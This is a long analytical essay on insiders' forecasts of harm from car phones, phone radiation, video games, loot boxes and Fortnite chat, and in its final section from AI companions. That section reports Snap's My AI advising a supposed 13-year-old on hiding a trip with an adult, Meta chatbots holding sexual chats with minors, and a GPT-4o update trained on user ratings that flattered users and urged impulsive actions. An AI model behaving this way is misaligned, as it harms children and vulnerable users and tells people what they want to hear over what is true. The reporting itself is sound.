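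Drivers were the wireless industry's main customers in the 1980s and early 1990s, supplying at least 75% of its revenue by one analyst's estimate. A 1984 advertisement showed an executive at the wheel with the line "Can your secretary take dictation at 55 mph?" Nynex sold its car phone as a rolling office, but whoever wrote the owner's manual evidently saw the danger and told people not to use the phone in a moving vehicle. A company representative called this advice only a "suggestion", according to Fox News' *Classic car phone ad pitches a rolling office and distracted driving*.

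### Crash risk

In 1997 researchers reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drivers were four times as likely to crash while using a phone, about the same increase as from driving at the legal alcohol limit, and that hands-free phones were no safer. Strayer, who had left GTE for the University of Utah, also found a fourfold risk in a driving simulator, where people on calls missed obvious sights along the road. In a simulator the same person can drive the same route with and without a call, so any difference can't come from reckless people making more calls.

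The estimate that calls quadruple the risk of a crash may be too high for everyday calls. The US government estimated that 11% of drivers were on the phone at any moment in 2007, about double the share a decade earlier. If every call quadrupled the risk, phones would have caused about a quarter of all crashes in 2007, and the growth in calling would have raised the number of crashes by about 14% over the decade. Reported crashes instead fell from 6.7 million to 6 million, as the industry often pointed out. Safer cars and roads may explain the fall, but drivers may also save calls for easy stretches of road.

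Studies that film people in their own cars can capture this kind of behavior. One from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute found that hands-free devices limited the risk of talking, but that dialing was seriously dangerous. The evidence is therefore strongest for dialing, which Cooper wanted to block.

Official counts of the deaths are probably far too low. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) reports 3,208 deaths in crashes that involved a distracted driver, or 8% of all road deaths. Only 41% of the dead were distracted drivers. Phones played a part in crashes that killed 437 people. These figures come from police reports, but some states' forms have no box for distraction, and drivers have good reason not to admit texting.

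A separate estimate, based on a study that observed drivers directly, was that 29% of all crashes involved distraction. NHTSA used that figure to estimate about 12,400 distraction-related deaths in 2021, Smart Cities Dive reported, compared with an official count of 3,521. If police miss phones as often as they miss other distractions, the 437 deaths in 2024 would be about 1,500. That is a rough guess, and some of those crashes would have happened anyway. The share of drivers observed handling a device rose from 2.2% in 2015 to 4.5% in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Distracted Driving*.

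This evidence weakens the companies' reassurances. In 2001 AT&T, Sprint and Cingular opposed a California bill to require hands-free devices, although their own brochures told customers to use such devices. They said that educating drivers was working and that research had not shown phones to be a major cause of accidents. Steve Largent, who later ran the industry's trade group, the CTIA, conceded that opposing the bill had been "a mistake" and that the education had fallen short. He also said of distracted driving, "This was never something we anticipated." Largent may not have anticipated it, but Cooper and Lucky did.

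### How George Carlo came to warn the industry

In January 1993, David Reynard said on national television that a mobile phone had caused his wife's fatal brain tumor. The CTIA promised a research program within days. Its president, Tom Wheeler, told reporters that the program would "re-validate the findings of the existing studies", according to The Nation's *How Big Wireless Made Us Think That Cell Phones Are Safe*. But Mother Jones' *Cell Phone Nightmare Returns* (1999) reported that there were no existing studies of phone safety.

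He chose George Carlo, an epidemiologist who had worked for other industries under attack, to run the program. Carlo counts as an insider because the industry commissioned him. He says the companies cut off his funding in 1995, after he found that digital phones interfered with pacemakers, and restored it only when he agreed to drop several subjects, including phones and driving.

In February 1999 Carlo told federal regulators that five experiments on cells raised questions about phone radiation, according to RCR Wireless' *NEW WTR FINDINGS RAISE QUESTIONS*. On October 7 he wrote to the heads of the phone companies that the risk of a rare type of brain tumor had more than doubled among phone users, and that tumors on the right side of the head seemed to be correlated with holding the phone on the right. He wrote that laboratory tests for genetic damage were "definitely positive". Carlo had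 also found a 50% higher risk of acoustic neuroma, a benign tumor of the auditory nerve, after six years of use. He asked the companies to tell customers, so that they could decide how much of this "unknown risk" to take.

Wheeler replied the next day that Carlo had never given the CTIA the studies and that no peer-reviewed journal had published them. But The Nation reports that Carlo had repeatedly briefed Wheeler and other executives. The industry did agree with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to repeat two of the program's studies with positive findings, according to RCR Wireless' *Carlo calls cooperative effort `conflict of interest'*.

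Carlo is hard to present as a hero. Louis Slesin, who edits a newsletter on radiation and is himself critical of the industry, argues in Microwave News' *Show Me the Studies!* (2018) that the program did very little original research and that Carlo turned against the CTIA only when the money ran out. Carlo has said the program commissioned more than 50 studies, but Slesin says Carlo has never produced a list of them. According to Gregson (1999), in *D.C. NOTES*, by October 1999 Carlo was also selling a phone safety guide, with a discount for people who bought a large coffee at 7-Eleven. The program's findings could still be right, and the most important ones were published in a journal.

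### Fourteen phone users

*Handheld Cellular Telephone Use and Risk of Brain Cancer* (Muscat, Malkin and colleagues, 2000) reported the tumor study that Carlo's program had helped to fund. The researchers asked hospital patients with and without brain cancer about their phone use. In their results, an odds ratio of 2 would mean roughly double the risk.

| Type of tumor | Phone users among patients | Phone users among controls | Adjusted odds ratio (95% range) |
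|---|---|---|---|
| All brain cancers | 66 of 469 (14%) | 76 of 422 (18%) | 0.85 (0.6 to 1.2) |
| Rare neuroepithelial tumors | 14 of 35 (40%) | 76 of 422 (18%) | 2.1 (0.9 to 4.7) |

Muscat and colleagues found no higher risk of brain cancer among phone users overall. The doubling that Carlo reported was based on 14 people, and its confidence interval includes no effect. Mother Jones called the increase statistically significant, but it was not significant in the published analysis, which adjusted for age, education and other differences. The researchers also compared several tumor types and brain regions, so one unusual result could easily arise by chance.

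Tumor location gave no stronger evidence of a link. Among 41 patients, 26 had the tumor on the side where they held the phone and 15 on the other side, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.06). In the temporal lobe, which absorbs the most radiation, 5 tumors were on the phone side and 9 on the other. Patients also knew where their tumors were when they answered, which may have affected their memory of which side they used.

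The study couldn't show that phones didn't cause cancer either. Users had owned a phone for less than three years on average and typically talked for two or three hours a month, which is very little exposure for a disease that may take decades to appear.

### What later studies found

In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified phone radiation as "possibly carcinogenic", mainly because of two large studies that asked patients about their past phone use. In one, the heaviest users had a 40% higher risk of glioma, the most common type of malignant brain tumor. But people with a brain tumor may overestimate how much they used their phones because they are looking for a cause.

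The WHO later commissioned a review of the evidence in humans, *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024). It combined the results of 63 articles and found that phone users had a relative risk of 1.01 for glioma, with a range of 0.89 to 1.13, and 1.03 for acoustic neuroma. Neither risk rose with years of use or hours of calls. The reviewers had moderate confidence in these results. They did not assess Carlo's rare tumors separately, so his most specific claim has not been tested as thoroughly.

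The COSMOS study avoids the problem of memory by asking people about their phone use before anyone falls ill and checking the answers against phone companies' records. *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk* (Feychting, Schüz and colleagues, 2024) reports on 264,574 adults in five European countries, followed for a median of seven years. The study found no higher risk among people who had used phones for 15 years or more. In the top tenth of users, who had spent at least 1,908 hours with a phone to the ear, the risk of glioma was 7% higher, but that group had only 20 cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from 38% lower to 86% higher.

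So a moderate risk from very heavy use remains possible. "Very heavy" starts at about 21 minutes a day for 15 years, which many people exceed. The absolute risk would still be small, because about 8 in 100,000 participants developed glioma each year and an 86% increase would add about 7. The risk from heavy use that starts in childhood and continues for decades is even less certain, because COSMOS recruited only adults.

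National cancer rates are somewhat reassuring. *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use* (2025) reports that rates of most brain tumors in the United States stayed level from 2000 to 2021, including in the parts of the brain nearest the phone, though a weak link is still possible. *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use* (2026) objects that phones might make existing tumors grow faster, and that studies comparing users with non-users could miss this. That is possible in principle, but faster growth should lead to earlier diagnoses and raise national rates for a time, and there is little sign of that.

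The biology is still in dispute. Phone radiation is too weak to break DNA directly, and nobody has established another way for it to cause cancer at permitted levels. One possible mechanism is oxidative stress in cells. Henry Lai, a biochemist, keeps a list of 367 papers on it, and 89% of them report an effect, according to *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation* (2025). Journals prefer positive results, though, so such a list is a biased sample, like a collection of leaked memos. Karipidis and colleagues cite an analysis of 225 experiments on genetic damage, which found that better studies tended to report smaller effects and that higher doses did not do more damage.

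Some animal experiments have linked the radiation to cancer, but *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies* (2025) acknowledges that their implications for people are unclear without a known mechanism. Critics have also attacked the methods of Karipidis and colleagues. A WHO task group has yet to assess all the reviews together, according to *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields and the World Health Organization's programme*.

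### Why the two warnings ended differently

| Prediction | Mechanism | Direction | Size | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper, early 1960s: dialing while driving is dangerous | Supported | Supported | Did not expect so many drivers to do it | Right about drivers |
| Phone companies, 2001: educating drivers is enough | Weak | Wrong, as the CTIA later conceded | Overstated | Not specified |
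| Wheeler, 1993: research will show that phones are safe | None given | Right so far about cancer | Not forecast | Unresolved for the heaviest users |
| Carlo, 1999: phones may cause tumors and genetic damage | Disputed | Not found for common tumors | Overstated | Unresolved for rare tumors and the heaviest users |

Cooper could see without statistics how phones distract drivers, because he had driven past his own exit while talking on one. Researchers can test this within a week by putting 40 people in a driving simulator, calling them, and counting the red lights they miss. To test Carlo's claim about cancer as directly, they would have to follow 100,000 phone users for a year to see about 8 gliomas, and then wait perhaps 20 years in case the tumors grow slowly. With so few cases, chance and faulty memory can easily make the risk appear doubled.

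IEEE Spectrum's *Are Mobile Phones Safe?* described a study that tested both warnings. Researchers examined the causes of death of nearly 300,000 American phone users, and only deaths from motor vehicle collisions showed signs of rising with minutes of use. The follow-up lasted only a year, which is too short for most cancers to develop.

For ordinary phone use, Carlo's warning about tumors now looks like a false alarm, but it was still worth investigating. In May 1999 the FDA asked the National Toxicology Program (1999), a federal research body, for animal tests, because no long-term studies at several doses existed. By the end of that year, more than 86 million Americans had mobile phones. If phones had raised the risk of glioma by half, and the disease was about as common among these users as in COSMOS, they would have caused roughly 3,500 extra cases a year. Companies could also easily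 have told customers what they knew, as Carlo asked, and worried customers could have used a headset.

The industry's choice of what to study is harder to defend. It spent about $27 million researching a cancer scare that had reached national television. If Carlo's account is right, it also made him leave out driving, although a few simulator sessions could have shown that using a phone at the wheel was dangerous.

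## Video games: violence, spending and the safety of children

The fear that violent video games make children violent dominated public discussion of games for years, as the fear of brain cancer did for phones. Later research has given little support to the worst version of either fear. The known warnings from inside the games industry were mostly about other harms: how long people play, how much they spend, and who can talk to children through a game.

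### Aggression and violent crime

Most warnings about violent games came from psychologists, politicians and parents, and the industry rejected them. In 2005 the American Psychological Association (APA) concluded that violent games could increase aggression and called for a more accurate rating system. Game Developer reported that Doug Lowenstein, head of the industry's trade group, the Entertainment Software Association, replied that the APA had not looked carefully enough at research challenging such claims.

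This debate has often confused aggression with violent crime. Aggression in these studies can mean shouting or shoving, which many children do without ever committing a serious assault. Evidence about one is therefore weak evidence about the other.

Two analyses that people cite for opposite conclusions found nearly the same correlation between violent games and later aggression. In 2018 the psychologist Jay Hull and colleagues pooled longitudinal studies and found that children who played violent games became slightly more aggressive over time, with a correlation of 0.078. Hull told Scientific American that the effect was relatively small but "not inconsequential". Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people. They found a correlation of 0.059 and concluded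 that there was no substantial long-term link.

With a correlation of 0.059, about 52% of teenagers who play violent games more than most would also be more aggressive than most, compared with 50% if there were no link. Drummond and colleagues had decided in advance to treat anything below 0.10 as too small to matter. One of their reviewers wanted a cutoff of about 0.04, which the results of both analyses would have exceeded, and another wanted 0.2, which is higher than either result.

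The games may not cause even this small difference. Drummond and colleagues gave each study points for good practices, such as using a standard measure of aggression and not having players rate the violence of their own games. In the studies with more of these practices, the correlation was only 0.012, which could easily be chance. Correlations were also slightly smaller in studies that followed children for longer, but if the harm built up over time, they should have been larger. Christopher Ferguson, the longtime skeptic of media effects, is one of the three authors, and the 0.012 figure comes from an exploratory analysis. But the team published its list of good practices before starting, so it could not have chosen them to fit the result.

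Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, also fixed their analysis in advance. They asked 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds what they had been playing, used official ratings to judge how violent the games were, and asked the teenagers' carers how aggressive the teenagers had been over the past month. They found no link between violent games and aggression. According to Drummond and colleagues, most of the 10 to 12 preregistered studies of violent games by 2020 had found no link either. Teague, Somoray and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development*, report a higher correlation of 0.16 between gaming and aggression, but their figure covers video games in general, and there were signs that studies finding no link went unpublished.

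In 2020 the APA reviewed the evidence again. It described a small, reliable link between violent games and behavior such as "yelling and pushing", but found "insufficient scientific evidence to support a causal link" with violent behavior. GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour* reported this as a finding of no causal link, which is a stronger claim. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* (2024) argues that the APA's statement is reasonable, but only if read carefully.

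These studies were too small to rule out a rare effect on violent crime, but a large effect would probably show up in national crime rates. Violent crime in the United States roughly halved between the early 1990s and the late 2010s, while games became far more popular and realistic. Many other things changed in those years, but games seem unlikely to have been a major cause of violence.

The industry's denial has therefore held up well on violent crime and fairly well on aggression, where the effect is probably zero or very small. Lowenstein was right that the evidence was weaker than the APA thought, though a trade group would probably have said so even if the evidence had been strong.

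### How loot boxes work

A loot box is a random reward in a game, which players can often buy. In the soccer game *FIFA*, made by Electronic Arts (EA), players pay real money for a virtual currency called FIFA points. They exchange the points for a pack of mystery items such as player cards, kits and badges, as the privacy group EPIC explained when it asked for a federal investigation. Players use the cards to build a team in a mode called Ultimate Team. If they don't get the card they wanted, they can buy another pack.

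Suppose 1% of packs contain a certain star's card and each pack costs $2. Someone who buys 100 packs for $200 still has a 37% chance of not getting the card. They would need about 300 packs, or $600, to have a 95% chance of getting it. Someone who could buy the card directly would know the price beforehand.

In 2021 an anonymous insider gave the Canadian broadcaster CBC a 54-page EA document about *FIFA 21*. The document called Ultimate Team "the cornerstone" of the game and said that EA was "doing everything we can to drive players there", according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Leaked EA document says FIFA 21 is driving people to loot boxes*. Ultimate Team modes, including those in EA's American football and hockey games, brought in about $1.5 billion in the 2020 financial year, or 27% of the company's revenue. Video Games Chronicle's *Leaked EA presentation says company is doing ‘everything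 it can’* reported that this was the third year in a row in which the modes had brought in more than $1 billion.

EA replied that people were reading the document without context. The document said players would be "incentivized to convert", which EA said meant moving from *FIFA 20* to *FIFA 21*, not spending money, according to PCGamesInsider.biz's *EA clarifies what 'conversion' means in leaked FIFA Ultimate Team documents*. That may be what "convert" meant, but it doesn't explain why EA wanted to "funnel" players from other modes into the one with paid packs.

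The document is good evidence of what EA wanted, but it contains no known forecast of harm. The insider made the forecast when he called the packs "very obviously unregulated gambling". He said he went to the press partly because of research linking loot boxes to gambling, so he was mostly repeating what outsiders had said about harm.

### What designers said about rewards

Designers knew that unpredictable rewards hold people's attention, the principle Tristan Harris compared to a slot machine. Ben Lewis-Evans, a researcher at Epic Games, told developers in 2017 that rewarding people "on a variable schedule" was what mattered and that it produced "strongly motivated players", according to Shacknews' *GDC 2017*. Torulf Jernström, who ran the mobile games studio Tribeflame, gave a talk in 2016 on how to make money from "whales", the few players who spend very heavily. In PocketGamer.biz's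 *How can mobile developers monetise with "whales" in mind*, he advises letting players spend $1,000 on in-game purchases and calls even that figure "lowballing it".

John Hopson was more skeptical of how much these techniques could do. In 2001, as a psychology student who had never worked in the industry, he wrote an influential article on using reward schedules in games, and by 2012 he was head of user research at the studio Bungie. In *10 Years of Behavioral Game Design with Bungie's Research Boss*, Hopson (2012) wrote that the techniques worked but that enthusiasts and critics had both "radically overstated" their power. He pointed out that nobody thinks a coffee shop's loyalty card overrides its customers' will. He also wrote that developers who relied on rewards and neglected fun had generally lost out to those who offered both.

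The loyalty card is a poor comparison for loot boxes because its reward is predictable. A much closer comparison would be a card that gave free coffees at random and let customers pay for another try. But Hopson was writing about rewards in general, and his claim that designers are responsible for the reward schedules they create also applies to loot boxes.

### Loot boxes and gambling problems

Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that those who spent more on loot boxes had more severe gambling problems. Loot box spending accounted for 5.4% of the variation in severity, compared with 0.4% for other in-game purchases. People with gambling problems might have been especially keen to answer a survey about loot boxes, so Zendle and Cairns (2019), in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, repeated the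 survey with 1,172 gamers who did not know what it was about. The figure was almost the same, at 5.1%. Zendle, Meyer and Over (2019), in *Adolescents and loot boxes*, found a stronger link among 1,155 people aged 16 to 18, with loot box spending accounting for 12% of the variation.

Loot box spending is linked to gambling problems much more strongly than other purchases are, which suggests that people with gambling problems don't just spend more on everything. But it's unclear from this difference whether loot boxes lead people to gamble or attract people who already like games of chance.

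In a longitudinal study of people aged 18 to 25, Gabriel Brooks and Luke Clark found that, among those who did not gamble at the start, those who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling six months later. Spending on items with known contents did not predict whether people started gambling. A study of Spanish adolescents also found that involvement with loot boxes predicted later online gambling.

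Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025), in *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, tried to repeat the result in British Columbia. Loot box spending again predicted how much people later spent on gambling. It also predicted who started gambling, but that finding is not fully independent because the analysis used the earlier study's results as its starting point. The sample was very small, beginning with 83 people who said they did not currently gamble. Of these, 35 had gambled in the past, and only 54 answered the second survey. Across the whole sample, people who dropped out had typically spent twice as much on loot boxes as those who stayed.

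*Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder* (2025) reviewed the longitudinal research. In all five studies of adolescents, things like loot boxes and gambling advertisements predicted later gambling problems, but only two of the four studies of adults found a similar link. Two studies also tested whether gambling predicted later gaming, and neither found that it did.

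Together, this evidence makes it fairly likely that loot boxes lead some young people to gamble. But an impulsive 17-year-old might buy loot boxes this year and gamble next year simply because gambling becomes legal at 18 or 19. A company could settle the matter with a randomized trial that let some players buy cards directly, sold others only random packs, and checked a year later who had started gambling.

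The harm is probably concentrated in a minority of players. *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1*, which compared 1,495 loot box buyers with 1,223 people who bought other game content, concluded that any risks were likely to fall mostly on people already at risk, such as those with gambling problems. Researchers know less about "gacha" games, which are built around paid random draws. *Social communities in gacha gaming and adolescent problem gambling risk* (2026) notes that most studies have either grouped these games with loot boxes or covered only adults.

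### Voice chat in *Fortnite*

*Fortnite*, made by Epic Games, matches players with strangers for online battles. In a 2019 survey, 53% of American children aged 10 to 12 said they played it every week, compared with 33% of teenagers aged 13 to 17. The US government sued Epic in December 2022 over how it treated these children, and the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2022) quotes at length from staff emails. The government's lawyers chose which passages to quote, and Epic settled without a trial, so no court tested the allegations.

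In August 2017, shortly after Fortnite launched, Epic's director of user experience emailed the company's leaders to ask for "basic toxicity prevention". The director wrote that a lot of children were surely playing and urged them to "avoid voice chat or have it opt-in at the very least". In October, Epic added voice chat to the game's Battle Royale mode and left it on by default. The email was sent before that mode launched and is one of the most specific pre-launch forecasts on record from any company.

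Within two weeks a well-known gamer was verbally abusing a young player in front of thousands of people online. An Epic employee wrote that "we honestly should have seen this coming". By then the company had added a switch to turn voice chat off, but had put it in the middle of a detailed settings page. One of the game's programmers described visiting relatives who muted the television because they did not know how to turn the chat off.

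In June 2018 Epic's user experience team compared *Fortnite* with other games and again recommended making voice chat opt-in. The team argued that Epic would lose little, because most players did not use voice chat with strangers and those who liked it could turn it on. When another company, Riot Games, made text chat opt-in, players chatted just as much but less abusively. Epic's leaders praised the research but kept chat on by default. Epic added parental controls in June 2019 and turned off voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers in September 2022, five years after the first warning, according to Popular Science's *‘Fortnite’ owner agrees to $520 million FTC settlement* (2022).

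The team was clearly right about the mechanism and the direction. Parents and players complained to Epic about harassment, and news stories described adults who had met children in the game and coerced them into sending sexual images. Nobody knows how many children this happened to. In May 2018 an employee counted 834 support requests from the past year that contained the words "kill myself" and 485 that contained "suicide". Some came from players who had been told to kill themselves, but a word count can't distinguish these from requests in which a child used the same words to complain about a lost costume. Also, most children who hear something upsetting never contact the company.

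Epic agreed to pay a $275 million penalty in this case. The order also forbids Epic from turning on chat for children under 13 without a parent's consent, or for teenagers without their own or a parent's consent. The Los Angeles Times' *FTC hits Epic Games with record $520 million in penalties over Fortnite* (2022) reported that Epic said it had already introduced stricter privacy settings for all players under 18.

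### Unwanted charges

In a separate case, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Epic of charging players for things they had not meant to buy. A player could spend money by pressing a single button while waking the game from sleep mode, or by hitting the wrong button while trying to view an item. Until 2018, children could also buy the game's currency with a saved credit card without a parent's approval. According to the FTC, employees repeatedly warned that "huge" numbers of users were being wrongly charged, and Epic ignored them and more than a million complaints. The FTC also alleged that Epic had used internal tests to make the cancel and refund buttons harder to find. Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds.

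These warnings were internal measurements of charges that were already happening. They were unusually easy to check, because unwanted charges appear on bank statements. A million complaints seems enough to justify the word "huge", even though it is only about one for every 400 of the game's 400 million players. Most people probably don't complain about a small charge, and Epic locked the accounts of some who disputed theirs with their credit card company.

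### Roblox

Roblox, a platform where people play games made by other users, has faced similar accusations about contact with strangers. In 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that American police had arrested at least two dozen people since 2018 on suspicion of abducting or abusing victims they had met or groomed there. The same year a former product designer told the investment firm Hindenburg Research that safety measures which limited engagement hurt the company's metrics, and that its leaders often did not want them. Roblox rejected Hindenburg's report, and Hindenburg stood to profit from damaging claims because it had bet that Roblox's share price would fall.

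Louisiana, Kentucky and Texas sued Roblox in 2025, and in January 2026 the company began requiring users worldwide to pass an age check before chatting. The arrests show that the danger was real, but not how common it was, because police never learn of many such crimes. The designer's account is weaker evidence of foresight than the Epic emails, because the designer gave it after leaving the company and after several years of arrests.

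### Excessive play

In 2007 the designer Jonathan Blow told an industry conference in Montreal that game companies were exploiting players "in an unethical way". He mainly criticized what he called scheduled rewards, such as a nicer sword after so many hours of killing monsters. Boyer and Alexander (2007), in *MIGS 2007*, report that he compared some of these rewards to food and others to drugs, and said designers resorted to drugs because they didn't know how to make food. With tens of millions of players, he said, this became "a public mental health issue". According to Filmmaker Magazine, the designer Bennett Foddy, who has studied addiction, said that "the design of videogames is the design of addiction".

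Some people do lose control of their play. The World Health Organization recognized gaming disorder in 2019, defining it by loss of control and by continued play despite serious harm, usually over at least a year. In a 2021 analysis, Matthew Stevens and colleagues estimated its prevalence at about 3%, or 2% in studies with better samples. If 2% of 50 million players have the disorder, that is a million people, which would justify Blow's concern about scale. But these surveys can't show how many of them would have avoided the disorder if the games had been designed differently.

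For typical players, the best evidence comes from companies' records of play time, which are much more accurate than people's memories. Niklas Johannes, Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski (2021) matched such records with surveys of 3,274 adults who played one of two games, and found that those who played more felt slightly better, though happier people may have had more time to play. In 2022 Vuorre and colleagues followed 38,935 players of seven games over six weeks and found almost no effect in either direction. They estimated that someone would have to play about 10 hours a day more than usual to notice a change in well-being.

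These results count against the idea that playing more makes the average adult unhappy. They provide little evidence about children or people with gaming disorder. Each company recorded only its own game, so a person who switched to another game would appear to have played less. Blow's complaint was also partly about wasted time, and people can waste time without feeling worse.

In November 2019, the Chinese government tried to reduce heavy play by limiting people under 18 to 90 minutes of online games on most days and three hours on holidays. David Zendle and his colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 7 billion hours of play from Chinese accounts and found no credible evidence of a drop in heavy play. Accounts were 1.14 times as likely to be played heavily in a given week after the rules began.

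However, the researchers could not tell which accounts belonged to children. If children made up 10% of heavy players and the rules halved their number, the total number of heavy players would fall by only 5%, and a modest rise among adults could hide that. So although the study is good evidence that the rules did not reduce heavy play overall, it is weak evidence that they failed to reduce it among children.

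| Prediction | Mechanism | Direction | Size | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders: violent games make young people violent | Unresolved | Slight link with aggression, none found with violent crime | Greatly overstated | Unresolved |
| Games industry, 2005: the evidence for harm is weak | Not specified | Right so far about violent crime, unresolved for aggression | About right | Not specified |
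| *FIFA* insider, 2021: paid packs are unregulated gambling | Supported | Link with gambling problems supported, cause likely but unproven | Not forecast | Not specified |
| Epic staff, 2017: voice chat should not be on by default with so many children playing | Supported | Supported | Not forecast | Supported |
| Epic staff: "huge" numbers of players are wrongly charged | Supported | Supported | Probably right | Supported |
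| Former Roblox designer, 2024: leaders resist safety measures that reduce engagement | Plausible | Danger to children supported | Not forecast | Supported |
| Blow, 2007: scheduled rewards harm players on a large scale | Plausible | Not found for typical adults, unresolved for people with gaming disorder | Overstated for most players | Too broad |

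## AI companions and advisors: the warnings so far and the first evidence

Few insiders in the older industries are known to have objected to a feature before its release, as Epic's staff did with voice chat. Early objections seem more common in the AI industry, probably because some AI companies employed safety researchers before they had many customers. Several of these researchers made real launch forecasts. But chatbots are so new that most of the evidence covers weeks of use rather than years.

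An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. An AI advisor is one they use for guidance on personal, medical, financial or political decisions. The same product is often both. For example, someone may ask ChatGPT about a rash and later confide in it about a divorce.

### Early warnings at Google and Snap

In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's AI safety experts warned executives in a slide presentation that people who took life advice from AI could experience "diminished health and well-being" and a "loss of agency", according to NDTV's *Google Is Developing An AI Assistant That Offers Life Advice* (2023). They also thought that some people who grew too dependent on AI might believe it was sentient, Firstpost reported. Google had not yet released a chatbot to the public, so this was a forecast, though the staff did not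 estimate how many people would be harmed or how badly.

Google launched its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023 and said Bard would not give medical, financial or legal advice. By that August, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, was working on at least 21 tools for life advice, planning and tutoring. In April 2024, DeepMind researchers warned more broadly that human-like conversation with AI assistants could lead to inappropriate emotional bonds and a loss of autonomy, and that assistants might put their developers' interests ahead of their users', according to The Decoder. Companies had mostly not yet released such assistants, as Axios' *Google finds AI agents pose fresh ethical challenges* (2024) noted.

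Snap added a chatbot called My AI to Snapchat in early 2023. Senior engineering managers called the rollout "reckless" because Snap had not tested the bot enough, according to Utah Policy's *Majority of Utah's Snapchat lawsuit unredacted*. Other employees warned that the bot "can be tricked into saying just about anything", Missoula Current reported. Both remarks are quoted in Utah's lawsuit against Snap, and it is unclear how many of the messages came before the launch.

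Outsiders confirmed the warning almost immediately. In March 2023 Tristan Harris, by then a campaigner, publicized a test in which a colleague posed as a 13-year-old girl planning a trip with a 31-year-old man. My AI suggested ways to hide the trip from her parents and make her first sexual experience special. The test doesn't show how often real children received such answers, but the colleague needed no trick to get them.

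### Romantic chatbots at Meta

In early 2024 Meta's teams were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that people under 18 could use. Nick Clegg warned colleagues that sexual conversations could become a dominant use of the bots among teenagers and cause a backlash, according to Storyboard18. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes an employee who wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that would let parents turn the bots off, but that the AI group's leaders had resisted. Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to the companions despite warnings from safety staff that they were capable of sexual interactions, according to documents described in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

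These documents became public in January 2026 through New Mexico's lawsuit. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the state had quoted selectively, and that the same files show Zuckerberg directing that explicit conversations not be available to younger users. Both accounts could be true, because an executive can forbid explicit chat with minors and still reject controls that would have helped prevent it.

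In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) made the staff's concerns public. The newspaper's reporters also tested the bots and found that they would hold, and sometimes escalate, sexual conversations with users who said they were underage. Meta then changed the bots' behavior, according to Fortune (2025).

Four months later Reuters published parts of Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of rules for staff and contractors on what the chatbots could say. The standards allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

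Stone called these examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta had removed them. But so many departments had approved them that it is hard to see how they were inconsistent with company policy. The approvals also suggest that only some insiders saw the danger. Meta's chief ethicist might have told an outsider in early 2025 that the rules were fine.

The staff were right that the bots would talk this way with minors. We still don't know whether Clegg was right about how common it would be, though Meta could check his prediction against its own records.

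### OpenAI on attachment and erotic chat

In August 2024 OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card, a report on the risks and testing of a model that could hold spoken conversations. Some early testers had spoken to the model as if to a friend, saying things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI's staff wrote that people who socialize with AI might need other people less, which could benefit lonely people but might also affect healthy relationships. They called for longer-term research. Their forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong because it allows for both benefit and harm, but it did identify effects for the company to measure.

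OpenAI's advisers were blunter about a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT write erotica. OpenAI had picked the eight researchers and other experts for a council on well-being, so they count here as insiders. All eight objected when OpenAI briefed them in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that erotic chat could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to use it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", as Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported.

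The evidence already supports the second objection. OpenAI's age detection system at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the company's roughly 100 million weekly underage users, though many of them would never look for erotica. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had postponed the launch indefinitely. Because people haven't used the feature, nobody can test the prediction about dependence.

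### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an unusually clear test of insiders' judgement, because the company described what its testers had thought beforehand. It published this account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI said the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

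The problem began in training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that several changes that had looked good individually together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

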